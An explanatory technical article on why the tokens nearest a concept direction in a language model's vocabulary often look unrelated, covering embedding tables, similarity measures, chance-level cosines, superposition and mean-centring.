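# Nearest tokens to a concept direction in a language model: why they often look unrelated, and how to tell whether they mean anything

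## Token vectors, concept directions and what "nearest" means

A language model stores a vector, or list of numbers, for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. To interpret another vector in the model, researchers often list the vocabulary items whose vectors are nearest to it. For example, a researcher might build a direction for kindness, print the ten nearest items, and find that they seem unrelated to kindness or to each other.

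In *Sam Marks's Shortform*, Marks drew a vector's coordinates at random, so it stood for nothing, and got these ten nearest tokens from GPT-2-large, a model that OpenAI released in 2019: *characterized*, *Stra*, *Ire*, *sent*, *Shelter*, *Pil*, *stro*, *wired*, *Kor*, *Maul*. A concept direction with a similar list is not necessarily just as meaningless.

The same kind of search can also seem to work well. McCormick, in *Patterns and Messages*, ran the smallest GPT-2 on the sentence "The baseball player hit a home run" and compared vectors from its attention heads (the components that move information between positions in the text) with the vocabulary. For the word "home", one head in the first layer gave *pitchers*, *baseball*, *Cubs* and *outfielder*. For the same word, another head in that layer gave *mining*, *planet*, *ship*, *Water*, *Enterprise* and *carbon*. Whether the first list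 means more than the second depends on what the token vectors are, where the direction came from, and how the calculation defined "nearest".

### Tokens and their two tables

A token is a unit of text that the model reads and writes, such as a word, part of a word, or a symbol. The vocabulary is fixed before training, and different spellings can be separate tokens, so "run", "Run", "run" with a space before it and ".run" can each have their own vector.

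The embedding matrix is the table that gives each input token its starting vector, one row per token. GPT-2-large has 50,257 tokens and 1,280 dimensions (numbers per vector), so its table holds about 64 million numbers. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, uses the same vocabulary with 4,096 dimensions, according to its documentation page, EleutherAI's *GPT-J 6B*. Its table has 50,400 rows, but 143 of them correspond to no token, and a search that doesn't exclude them can return one. GPT-3 uses 12,288 numbers per token, according to Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean*.

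Training sets these numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts tend to end up with similar vectors. In Quanta Magazine's example, "dog" lies closer to "cat" than to "chair". This regularity is the reason to expect a readable neighbour list.

The nearest neighbours of a word are often variants of the word itself. In *Kronecker Embeddings*, Shravan (2026) looked up the nearest neighbours of test words in six recent models with 135 million to 671 billion parameters. In the largest, DeepSeek-V3-Base, all five nearest neighbours of "run" were "run" with different capitals, spaces or punctuation, rather than related words such as *running*, *runner* or *ran*. Such variants made up about two thirds of the top five for the two word families where he considered the count clean, and a little under half across all four families. The test set was small and the paper is a single-author preprint,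 but the pattern held in all six models. A top-ten list may therefore contain only four or five distinct words.

The second table, the unembedding matrix, is at the output end of the model. It holds the vectors that the model's final state is compared with to score each possible next token. Despite its name, it does not undo the embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a model that has no layers, only the two tables. Given "Barack", the model should predict "Obama", but if the second table inverted the first, "Barack" would score highest. The product of the two tables instead has to approximate the statistics of which token follows which. A token's input vector is used in the computations that follow once the token has appeared, while its output vector determines which final states will produce it.

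Some models use one table for both jobs, which is called weight tying. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, recommended it after finding that it improved the predictions of several language models. GPT-2, Gemma and the Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters tie their tables. Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, OLMo 2 and the Qwen3 models with 8 billion or more parameters use two separate tables.

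*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared two training runs of the open model OLMo-1B, one tied and one untied. In the untied run, a token's input and output vectors were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.012 (this measure of alignment, defined below, is 1 for vectors pointing the same way). Fitting the best linear map from one table to the other raised the average only to 0.574. So in an untied model the same direction has two neighbour lists, one per table, and there is no reason to expect them to agree.

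A tied model uses one table of vectors both to read tokens and to predict them, and that table is more like an output table than an input table. After the same kind of fitting, the tied table matched the untied run's output table at 0.719 and its input table at 0.525. Lopardo and colleagues attribute this to the training signal, about 70 per cent of which reached the shared table from the output side during the first thousand steps. There was only one OLMo run of each kind, and the two used different versions of the training data. However, Press and Wolf had also found that the tied table developed more like an output table in the much smaller networks of 2016. Tokens that are close together in GPT-2's tied table are therefore, to a large extent, tokens that the model predicts in similar contexts.

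### The residual stream

The residual stream is the vector that the model updates at each text position between the embedding and unembedding tables. It starts as the token's embedding (in GPT-2, plus a vector for the position). Each layer computes an output from the current vector and adds it back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and passes it to the unembedding matrix.

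Two observations by Elhage and colleagues matter for neighbour lists. First, the individual coordinates of the stream have no special status, because rotating every matrix that touches the stream in the same way leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Coordinate number 700 therefore need not correspond to anything, which is a large part of why people look for concepts in directions, each of which mixes many coordinates. Second, in the larger models they examined, the token vectors (embeddings and unembeddings) were concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, leaving most of the space for whatever else the layers pass to one another.

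### Where concept directions come from

A concept direction is a vector proposed as standing for one concept, whatever method produced it. The oldest method subtracts word vectors. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, built 28 directions this way, for scales such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, from the embedding matrices of Gemma-3 models. For each scale they took ten pairs of opposites and computed

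$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{a_j^{+}-a_j^{-}}{\lVert a_j^{+}-a_j^{-}\rVert}$$

where $a_j^{+}$ and $a_j^{-}$ are the vectors of the two words in pair $j$, $N$ is 10, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. Dividing each difference by its length gives every pair an equal say. The words that go into such a formula are the direction's seed words. A direction of this kind has two ends, and a list of the highest-scoring tokens covers only one of them; the cruel end of kind–cruel is at the bottom of the ranking.

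A second method uses activations, the vectors a model computes as it processes text. The researcher runs the model on sentences that involve the concept and on sentences that do not, averages the residual stream at one layer over each set, and subtracts one average from the other.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property from a model's vectors. A linear probe learns one weight per dimension, so its weights form a vector with as many dimensions as a token's vector and can serve as a direction. The property can also be a feature of spelling rather than meaning. *Mapping the semantic void*, an essay on GPT-J's embedding space, describes an earlier experiment in which probes trained on the token embeddings produced 26 directions, one for each letter of the alphabet. The direction with the highest cosine similarity to a token's vector matched the token's first letter 98 per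 cent of the time.

Directions can also come from the model's weights. Singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into pairs of input and output directions, ordered by how strongly the matrix amplifies each, and the leading singular vectors are candidates for whatever that part of the model handles. Researchers using this method try to infer a concept from the list of nearest tokens instead of choosing one in advance. The sign of each pair is arbitrary, so they need to read both ends of the token ranking.

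Sparse autoencoders also work without a chosen concept. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that learns to rebuild the model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, whose entries are called features. In *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024) cite sparse autoencoder experiments, alongside probing, as a sign that models may store features as directions in the residual stream. Marks discusses a case in which engineers shifted a model's activations along feature directions to stop it from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) in its code.

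Each of these methods can produce a vector with the same number of dimensions as a token vector. Comparing that vector with the vocabulary will therefore always return ten tokens, with no error message for a bad match, even if the direction came from the middle of the network and the token vectors came from the input embedding table.

### Three meanings of "nearest"

A neighbour list is the $k$ tokens whose stored vectors score highest against a direction under a stated measure. With $k=10$ and GPT-2's vocabulary, it shows about one token in five thousand. Write $w$ for a token's vector and $d$ for the direction. The dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results:

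$$w\cdot d=\sum_i w_i d_i$$

Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths, so that only the angle between the vectors counts:

$$\cos(w,d)=\frac{w\cdot d}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

It runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite). Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two points, and here the smallest value wins:

$$\lVert w-d\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_i (w_i-d_i)^2}$$

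The three can disagree completely. Take the direction $d=(1,0)$ and three invented tokens in two dimensions:

| Token | Vector | Length | Dot product | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 5 | **3** | 0.60 | 4.47 |
| B | (2.4, 0.7) | 2.5 | 2.4 | **0.96** | 1.57 |
| C | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 | **0.63** |

A ranks first by dot product, B by cosine and C by distance. B is closest in angle to the direction, at about 16 degrees. A is 53 degrees away, but its dot product is larger than B's because A is twice as long.

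Rearranging the definition of cosine shows why:

$$w\cdot d=\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert\cos(w,d)$$

The length of $d$ is the same for every token, so the ranking depends on the length of the token vector multiplied by the cosine of its angle with $d$. A long vector that is only moderately aligned with $d$ can rank above a short one that is almost perfectly aligned. Length also magnifies negative scores, so long vectors are common at both the top and the bottom of the ranking.

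*Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random directions*, a post about odd tokens in the GPT vocabulary, defines the nearest token as the one with the largest dot product and notes that a token is never nearest to any direction if its vector lies inside the cloud formed by the others. Some token further out always has a larger dot product. Under cosine similarity, every token is nearest to the direction of its own vector, with a score of 1, unless another token's vector points in exactly the same direction.

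Euclidean distance has a different weakness. A direction has no natural length, and distance depends on the length that it happens to be given. Stretch $d$ in the example to $(2,0)$ and the nearest token changes from C to B. Stretch it to $(20,0)$ and the nearest is A. The dot-product and cosine rankings stay put throughout. Expanding the square explains the drift:

$$\lVert w-d\rVert^2=\lVert w\rVert^2+\lVert d\rVert^2-2\,w\cdot d$$

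As $d$ grows, the last term outweighs the differences between the lengths of the token vectors, and the distance ranking becomes the dot-product ranking. If all token vectors had the same length, the three measures would rank the tokens in the same order for any direction.

Token vectors differ in length, and how much they differ depends on the table. Lopardo and colleagues plotted vector length against token frequency for OLMo-1B after 10,000 training steps. In the untied run's input table, nearly all lengths were between 0.8 and 1.0, so the choice between dot product and cosine would change little. In its output table, and in the tied run's single table, length rose with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences in the text sample, then fell for the most common tokens. A dot-product list from either table would tilt towards fairly common tokens, whatever the direction. These measurements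 are from early in training, and a finished model may look different.

The model itself uses the dot product to score possible next tokens. It rescales the final residual-stream vector, takes its dot product with each token's vector in the unembedding matrix, and then converts the scores to probabilities. The length of a token's unembedding vector therefore affects its score. Ignoring the rescaling, adding a small multiple $\alpha$ of the direction $d$ to the final vector changes the score of a token with unembedding vector $u$ by $\alpha\,u\cdot d$. The dot product with the unembedding matrix is therefore the right measure of which tokens a direction would promote at the very end of the model. (The logit lens applies the same multiplication to vectors from earlier layers.) An untied model never scores anything against the input embedding matrix, so any measure of nearness there is the researcher's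 choice.

Researchers measure nearness in different ways. Marks used cosine, as did Kozlowski and colleagues. Shravan also used cosine, but first centred the token vectors by subtracting their average. Some researchers also whiten the vectors, which evens out their spread in all directions. Either step can reorder the list. McCormick rescaled the token vectors to suit the layer under study and hid results dominated by very common or very rare tokens. Two people can therefore start from the same direction and model and correctly report different neighbours, so a list means little unless readers know which table of token vectors, measure and filters produced it.

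### Two separate questions

Whether the list of nearest tokens is coherent is a separate question from whether the direction carries content, though the list seems to answer the second question too. The list is coherent if its members share a property that a judge can name. The direction carries content if position along it tracks the concept in the model's vectors, or if moving the vectors along it changes what the model does.

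Another of Marks's random vectors had *determines*, *distinguishes*, *emphasizes*, *consists*, *operates* and *encompasses* among its ten nearest tokens. The list looks coherent, even though nobody had put a concept into the vector. McCormick found something like the reverse. One head's vector for the word "baseball" had neighbours that he called garbage, but the pattern of which later words attended to it looked meaningful. This is his impression of one head on one sentence, and he offers it only as a hint that the vector held some signal other than word meaning.

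Evidence on the second question can be gathered without a top-ten list. Kozlowski and colleagues checked their 28 directions by scoring 301 ordinary words on each and comparing the scores with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A direction can correlate this well with human ratings on words chosen for the purpose and still have ten fragments and odd tokens at the top of its ranking when the search covers the entire vocabulary.

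## How close unrelated tokens come by chance

Marks drew the coordinates of his random vectors from a normal distribution, which makes every direction in GPT-2-large's 1,280-dimensional space equally likely. Most of the resulting lists were a hodgepodge, such as *Columb*, *1900*, *sher*, *paed*, *000*, *mx*, *female*, *alt*, *GW*, *lvl*. He estimated that many of the ten tokens had something in common "perhaps 20%" of the time, as in the list with *determines* and other verbs of the same form.

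The 20 per cent figure is informal. Marks didn't report how many vectors he drew or what counted as having something in common, and the model is old. *Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random directions* describes a similar experiment on GPT-J, but it looked only for the top token in each direction, so its results can't be used to check the estimate. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for a current model.

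The nearest thing to a proper count comes from an older paper. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022) compared vectors that a model's feed-forward layers write into the residual stream with ten random vectors of matching mean and spread. Annotators looked for shared concepts among the top-scoring tokens. In GPT-2, they tied 37 per cent of the real vectors' top tokens to a concept, and 16 per cent of the random vectors'. In WikiLM, a model trained on Wikipedia text, the figures were 55.1 and 22.7 per cent. These are shares of tokens, whereas Marks estimated a share of lists, so the similarity between 16 per cent and Marks's 20 per cent means little. Both results do suggest that people regularly find patterns in lists from random directions, but the patterns are seldom about meaning. In GPT-2, annotators marked only 4 per cent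 of the random vectors' tokens as belonging to a semantic concept, against 24.9 per cent for the real vectors.

### The chance level

How high a cosine does a random direction reach? Take one token's vector and a random direction $v$ of length 1. Rotating the whole space changes no angles, so we can turn it until the token's vector lies along the first axis. The cosine is then just the first coordinate of $v$. The squares of the $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages $1/d$. The cosine therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation

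$$\sigma=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}$$

which is 0.028 for GPT-2-large and 0.0156 for a model with 4,096 dimensions, such as GPT-J. In GPT-2-large, about 95 per cent of tokens lie within roughly 3 degrees of a right angle to any given random direction.

Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) proved in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* that the angles between random vectors approach a normal distribution centered on 90 degrees as the number of dimensions grows. The fit is already close at five dimensions, so a normal curve is a safe approximation at 1,280 dimensions.

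A neighbour list, however, picks out the extremes of about 50,000 such cosines. A standard approximation for the largest of $V$ normal values gives

$$\max_i \cos(w_i,v)\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\ln V}{d}}$$

This runs somewhat high. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, urge people to stop using it unless the sample is "fantastically large". They recommend

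$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{e^{-\gamma}}{V}\right)$$

in which $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve and $\gamma\approx0.577$ is Euler's constant. For 10,000 values their formula gives 3.86 standard deviations, the exact answer is 3.85, and the square-root formula gives 4.29.

The tenth-highest value matters too, because a token has to beat it to get onto a top-ten list. The web page *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* describes an approximation by Blom, with a correction by Elfving, that also covers lower ranks. For GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, this approximation gives a tenth-highest score of 3.55 standard deviations, while DasGupta and colleagues' formula gives a highest score of 4.24.

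| Random direction, 50,257 tokens | $d=1{,}280$ | $d=4{,}096$ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of one cosine | 0.028 | 0.016 |
| Highest cosine, square-root formula | 0.130 | 0.073 |
| Highest cosine, better formula | 0.119 | 0.066 |
| Tenth-highest cosine | 0.099 | 0.055 |

The nearest token to a random direction in GPT-2-large should be about 83 degrees away from it, and the tenth nearest about 84 degrees. All ten are nearly perpendicular to the direction and rank as nearest only by chance.

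The closest tokens are also nearly tied. By the same approximation, the tenth and eleventh differ by about 0.0007, so a tiny change in the direction can swap them. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) describes this as a general effect of high dimensions. When all points are almost equally far away, a little noise is enough to change which are closest. Two practically identical directions can therefore give noticeably different lists if both lists are at chance level.

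The calculation treats the 50,257 cosines as independent, but related tokens have similar vectors. Nobel (2023) notes in *Gaussian Extreme Values* that the square-root formula is an upper bound on the expected maximum whether or not the values are independent. The top cosine for a random direction in GPT-2-large should therefore average no more than about 0.13, and dependence mostly lowers that average. The bound applies only to random directions. A direction taken from the model can have a higher top cosine simply because it shares a component with most of the vocabulary.

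Vocabulary size has little effect on the chance level, which depends on its logarithm. At 4,096 dimensions, tripling the vocabulary to about 150,000 raises the expected highest cosine from 0.066 to 0.070. The number of dimensions has much more effect, and quadrupling it halves the expected highest cosine. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore unremarkable in GPT-2-large but well above chance in a model with 4,096 dimensions.

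*Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) trained artificial tokens that control a model's output, such as one that makes it answer in French, and looked up their nearest vocabulary items in Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B. The French token's nearest neighbour was the word "French", and language tokens had cosines of 0.44 to 0.52 with the names of their languages. A token trained to combine two instructions, much as the word "and" does, had neighbours at only 0.09 to 0.10, which the paper calls near-random.

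Both models have 4,096 dimensions and vocabularies of roughly 130,000 to 150,000 tokens, so the highest cosine between a random direction and any token should be about 0.07. The language tokens are around 30 standard deviations from zero, so chance is not a plausible explanation for them. The "and" token is at about six, which is also more than a random direction would produce, but that doesn't make its neighbours meaningful. Training could have given it a component shared by many ordinary tokens, which would raise all its cosines together. "Near-random" describes how the list of neighbours reads, since the cosine itself is higher than chance.

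Chance produces even higher cosines when you search all pairs of tokens instead of comparing the vocabulary with one direction. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 1.26 billion pairs. If every token vector were random, the closest pair at 1,280 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.17. Cai and colleagues point out the same problem in statistics, where searching through enough unrelated variables will turn up a strong correlation.

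### Why the ten are usually unrelated

The chance level explains how near the ten tokens are, but not why they are so unrelated to each other. Words with similar uses have similar vectors, so we might expect a random direction to pass near a group of similar words and have several of them among its nearest tokens.

Marks gave a rough argument for why this usually fails to happen:

1. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to all of the roughly 50,000 tokens.
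2. Divide the tokens into clusters of related meaning. Each cluster has an average cosine with the direction, and its members are spread around that average.
3. As far as this one direction is concerned, a cluster looks much like a random sample of the vocabulary. Its members' cosines should therefore be about as spread out as everybody's.
4. That spread should be larger than the differences between cluster averages.
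5. The highest scores therefore go to tokens that are far out within their own clusters, and the top ten come mostly from different clusters.

He warned that he hadn't thought hard about it and could be badly wrong. The weak point is step 3. Tokens in a cluster have similar vectors, so their cosines tend to be high or low together. If a cluster of 50 were instead a random sample, its average cosine would have a standard deviation of only 0.004 in GPT-2-large, compared with 0.028 for single tokens, and the conclusion would follow easily.

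How much this matters depends on how similar they are. Suppose the vocabulary has 1,000 clusters of 50 tokens, any two tokens in the same cluster have cosine similarity $\rho$, and tokens in different clusters are perpendicular. Then the cosine of token $i$ in cluster $c$ with a random direction is approximately

$$s_{ic}=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,z_c+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_{ic}\right)$$

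where $z_c$ is a standard normal number that the whole cluster shares and $\varepsilon_{ic}$ is the token's own. The variance of the scores splits into a part between clusters, $\rho/d$, and a part within them, $(1-\rho)/d$. Marks's step 4 amounts to saying that $\rho$ is small.

At $\rho=0$ the clusters make no difference. All ten tokens come from ten different clusters about 96 per cent of the time.

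At $\rho=0.3$, the cluster whose centre is closest to the direction contributes about one token to the top ten. The largest of 1,000 normal values is about 3.24, so being in this cluster adds about $\sqrt{0.3}\times3.24\approx1.77$ standard deviations to a token's score. A token needs about 3.54 to make the top ten of 50,000, so the other 1.77 must come from its own part of the score, which has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.7}\approx0.84$. About 1.7 per cent of the cluster's 50 tokens reach that level, or 0.9 tokens on average.

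At $\rho=0.6$, membership in the closest cluster brings a token 2.51 standard deviations closer to the direction. About 5 per cent of the cluster's members make the top ten, where they fill two or three places. The list would still look mixed to most readers, though it might contain a suspicious pair of synonyms.

These are averages, and the coherent lists come from directions that happen to fall unusually close to a cluster's centre. In this model, one cluster fills at least half the list for fewer than one direction in a hundred at $\rho=0.3$, but for roughly one in five at $\rho=0.6$. The second figure resembles Marks's 20 per cent, but $\rho=0.6$ is an invented value, and other combinations of cluster size and similarity would give the same figure. The model supports only a narrower claim, that Marks's conclusion holds for loosely related words and begins to fail for clusters whose members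 are very similar.

Cluster size, which varies among real clusters, also matters a lot. At $\rho=0.6$, the expected number of tokens above the top-ten line reaches five for about one random direction in 4,700 if the cluster has 50 tokens, and for about one in 260 if it has 500. The larger cluster's centre doesn't have to be as close to the direction, because ten times as many tokens could lie far along it through their individual variation around the centre.

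A cluster that fills most of a random direction's list is therefore likely to be both large and tight. Verbs ending in *-s* are an example, since English has hundreds of common ones and they occur in similar grammatical positions. *Determines*, *consists* and *operates* have little in common in meaning, but each tends to follow a singular subject. Other large sets of tokens with similar uses, such as surnames or numbers, could also fill a list. Spelling variants of a single word are probably even closer together, but there are too few of them to fill ten places.

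We would have to measure how tight the clusters are in GPT-2-large. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* found that tokens differ in intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a token's neighbourhood spreads out. Using a single $\rho$ for the whole vocabulary is therefore a simplification.

Raw cosines between tokens are also a poor guide to $\rho$. Marks reported a cosine of 0.06 between *female* and *alt*, two tokens from the same random list, as a sign that they were unrelated. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, found that the average cosine between two tokens is 0.27 in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.31 in the medium one. If GPT-2-large is similar, 0.06 is unusually low even for an unrelated pair. A component that every token shares shifts all their scores by about the same amount and hardly affects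 the ranking, so $\rho$ should describe the similarity that remains after subtracting that component.

### More concepts than dimensions

The directions so far have been random, but a real concept direction can also have nearest tokens that are no closer to it than chance would produce. The explanation starts with how a model fits many concepts into a limited space.

A space with 1,280 dimensions has room for only 1,280 exactly perpendicular directions. Researchers often suppose that language models represent many more than 1,280 features (properties with their own directions) by letting the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. When one feature is active, a reading of any other includes a small false signal proportional to the overlap between their directions. These false signals can be tolerable if few features are active at once and a later nonlinear step removes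 small ones.

The overlaps can't all be made negligible. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use a known lower bound: among $n$ vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least

$$\kappa=\sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}}$$

When $n$ is much larger than $d$, this is close to $1/\sqrt d$. For 50,257 vectors in 1,280 dimensions it is 0.0276, while the typical overlap between random vectors is 0.0280. Even perfectly spaced directions would overlap about as much as random ones, so a model with this ratio of vectors to dimensions couldn't reduce the background overlap between its features much below chance.

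Liu and colleagues also examined the output tables of four model families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), treating each token as a feature. The mean squared overlap between token vectors fell roughly in proportion to $1/d$ as the models got wider, which this picture predicts. In Luisto's figures for GPT-2, the average cosine doesn't fit that pattern, because it rises from the small model to the medium one, but the spread around it falls from 0.054 to 0.047, close to the predicted ratio. In both models the spread is about one and a half times $1/\sqrt d$, so real token vectors are somewhat less evenly scattered than random ones.

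Papers on superposition often add that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. This holds in the limit, but gives only a rough idea of how many directions fit in a particular model. Luisto worked through the case of 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2. A standard theorem, applied directly, guarantees only 13 vectors with cosines below one third, although 768 exactly perpendicular ones exist. An upper limit based on area allows around $10^{134}$ vectors with cosines below 0.1. The number that people can actually construct seems to be between a thousand and a hundred thousand.

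Models may not keep their features as far apart as they can. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that related features point in partly similar directions because this lets the model apply what it has learned about one to another. The idea goes back to work on distributed representations in the 1980s. Overlap between related features makes a concept's own tokens rank higher in its neighbour list than they otherwise would.

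*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives another reason to question the standard picture. It studied trained toy networks with only an embedding and an unembedding layer. When these networks had too few dimensions, their features split into two groups, one with substantial vectors and one with vectors of almost no length, even though all the features were equally important. Only wider networks gave every feature a substantial vector. If language models behave this way, some concepts may have no usable direction in a narrow model, and a method that still returns one will return mostly noise.

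### How a real direction loses to chance

Even if a concept has a direction and the researcher has found it exactly, the tokens that express the concept may still not be among the ten nearest, because each word has many other properties. *Gentle*, for example, is a fairly common adjective, has two syllables, is usually lower-case, and can describe people or slopes. If each property contributes to the token's vector, the concept accounts for only a small part of that vector.

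In the simplest version, a token's vector is the sum of $m$ features, all perpendicular to each other and of equal size:

$$w=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\,(f_1+f_2+\dots+f_m)$$

The factor in front gives $w$ a length of 1. Its cosine with any one of its features is then

$$\cos(w,f_j)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}$$

A token with 100 equal features scores 0.1 on each of them. With 200 features the score is 0.071, and with 400 it is 0.05. In GPT-2-large, the tenth-highest score expected by chance is about 0.099. A token with 100 equal features therefore scores about the same as the closest unrelated tokens, and one with 400 scores about half as high.

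A cosine of 0.1 between two vectors means that one accounts for 1 per cent of the other's squared length, the same share as one of a hundred equal, perpendicular features. Luisto describes it as one vector explaining "10%" of another, which is misleading because the shares that add up across perpendicular parts are shares of squared length.

We can also ask how many of the concept's tokens will appear in the top ten. Suppose 30 tokens have the feature and the other 50,227 don't. Features in a crowded space overlap, which adds random noise with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt d$ to every token's score. The scores of the 30 are then centred on $1/\sqrt m$ and those of the rest on zero, and the top ten are the tokens with the highest scores across both groups.

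| Dimensions | Features per token | Cosine with the concept | Tenth-highest by chance | Concept tokens expected in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 100 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 9 |
| 1,280 | 200 | 0.071 | 0.099 | 4 |
| 1,280 | 400 | 0.050 | 0.099 | 1 |
| 4,096 | 100 | 0.100 | 0.055 | 10 |
| 4,096 | 200 | 0.071 | 0.055 | 10 |
| 4,096 | 400 | 0.050 | 0.055 | 7 |

Concept tokens fill most of the top ten in the first row, even though their expected similarity only equals the cutoff, because noise lifts about half of the 30 above 0.099, some of them well above. At 400 features, noise mostly lifts unrelated tokens into the top ten, because there are many more of them. They take nine of the ten places, and one concept token takes the other by chance.

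The concept's score, measured in standard deviations of the noise, is $\sqrt{d/m}$, so it depends only on the ratio of dimensions to features. The score is the same for a token with 1,280 features in a 4,096-dimensional model as for a token with 400 in GPT-2-large. If tokens in wider models carried the same number of features, the lists of nearest tokens would get clearer as models got wider. But wider models may well use the extra dimensions to store more features per token, in which case the improvement would be smaller or absent.

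In the 400-feature case, the list looks like one of Marks's hodgepodges, even though the direction is exactly right and all 30 tokens contain it. These tokens score about 1.8 standard deviations above zero on average, which is too little for a single token to stand out among 50,000. But that average is almost ten standard errors above zero, so the pattern is easy to detect if we already know which tokens to check. Kozlowski and colleagues' comparison with human ratings pools many chosen words in the same way.

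The numbers in the table depend on assumptions that are not quite true. There is no settled count of the features in a token's vector, so the values of 100, 200 and 400 are illustrative. Features are also probably not equal in size. The cosine with a feature is the square root of its share of the vector's squared length, so a concept that made up 5 per cent of a token's squared length would score 0.22 and easily reach the top of the list, however many minor features made up the rest. A direction for a word's main subject should therefore have a higher cosine with that word's token than a direction for a secondary quality such as formality or politeness.

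Overlap between related features would also help a concept's tokens stand out from unrelated ones. If a token has 400 equal features, including the concept, and five of the others have cosines of 0.3 to the concept and to each other, the token's score rises from 0.05 to about 0.12, which is above the chance cutoff in GPT-2-large.

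## The shared mean and the tokens that appear near everything

A model's activations usually share a large component, whatever the text is about, and a direction computed from them can contain it. The tokens that align with this component then rank highest for every concept. Like chance, this can push a concept's own words out of its neighbour list.

Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues showed this with GPT-2 XL in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023). They used GPT-3.5 to generate 200 very short stories in each of three genres, ran GPT-2 XL on them, and averaged its residual-stream vectors at layer 29 for each genre. They ranked tokens by their dot product with each average, and the same five tokens ranked highest, in the same order, for all three genres. The lists changed completely when they first subtracted the model's average activation on general web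 text, a step they call mean-centring.

| Genre | Top five before subtraction | Top five after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Fantasy | *unthinkable*, *enormous*, *massive*, *immense*, *fateful* | *enchanted*, *mystical*, *magical*, *awakened*, *sorce* |
| Science fiction | the same | *humankind*, *humanity*, *mankind*, *millennia*, *interstellar* |
| Sport | the same | *exhilar*, *victorious*, *triumph*, *cheering*, *triumphant* |

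To explain the result, they write each activation as a sum:

$$x_i=\alpha_i f+b+v_i$$

Here $f$ is the direction for the genre, $\alpha_i$ is its strength at position $i$, $b$ is the component that all activations share, and $v_i$ is everything else about that position. Averaging over many positions makes the $v_i$ roughly cancel, which leaves $\bar\alpha f+b$. If $b$ is much longer than $\bar\alpha f$, it determines the ranking. For example, if $b is three times as long as $\bar\alpha f$ for every genre, and the genre directions are perpendicular to $b$ and to each other, the averages for any two genres have a cosine similarity of 0.9. The average over general text is approximately $b$, so subtracting it leaves approximately $\bar\alpha f$.

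Plain averages and single activation vectors are therefore the directions most likely to be affected by $b$. Subtracting one average from another cancels $b$, as does subtracting one word vector from another. Jorgensen and colleagues suggest that steering methods which subtract an opposite concept may work partly because of this cancellation.

Their results at layer 1 were messier. Before subtraction, the fantasy and science-fiction lists shared *ruined*, *crumbling* and *Garland*, while the sport list consisted mostly of control characters and other junk tokens, such as *InstoreAndOnline*. Many of the same junk tokens were at the very bottom of the other two rankings. They probably have nearly identical vectors, so they move up and down the rankings together. Subtraction gave *Elven* and *warrior* for fantasy and *cosmic* and *interstellar* for science fiction, but only *swirling*, *clenched*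 and *pounding* for sport, which few people would connect to sport without a hint.

Mean-centring also changed how well the vectors steered the model. Jorgensen and colleagues averaged GPT-J's activations on examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and added the average to the model's activations on new inputs. At layer 15, centring raised accuracy across six tasks from 29.2 to 45.7 per cent. It didn't help at every layer, and the size of the shared component didn't predict which layers would benefit.

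### Measuring the shared component

Vectors that favour some directions over others are called anisotropic. The usual measure is the average cosine similarity between pairs chosen at random, which would be close to zero if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions. It is really a measure of the shared mean, because

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\cos(w_i,w_j)=\lVert\bar u\rVert^2$$

where $\bar u$ is the average of the $n$ vectors after scaling each to length 1.

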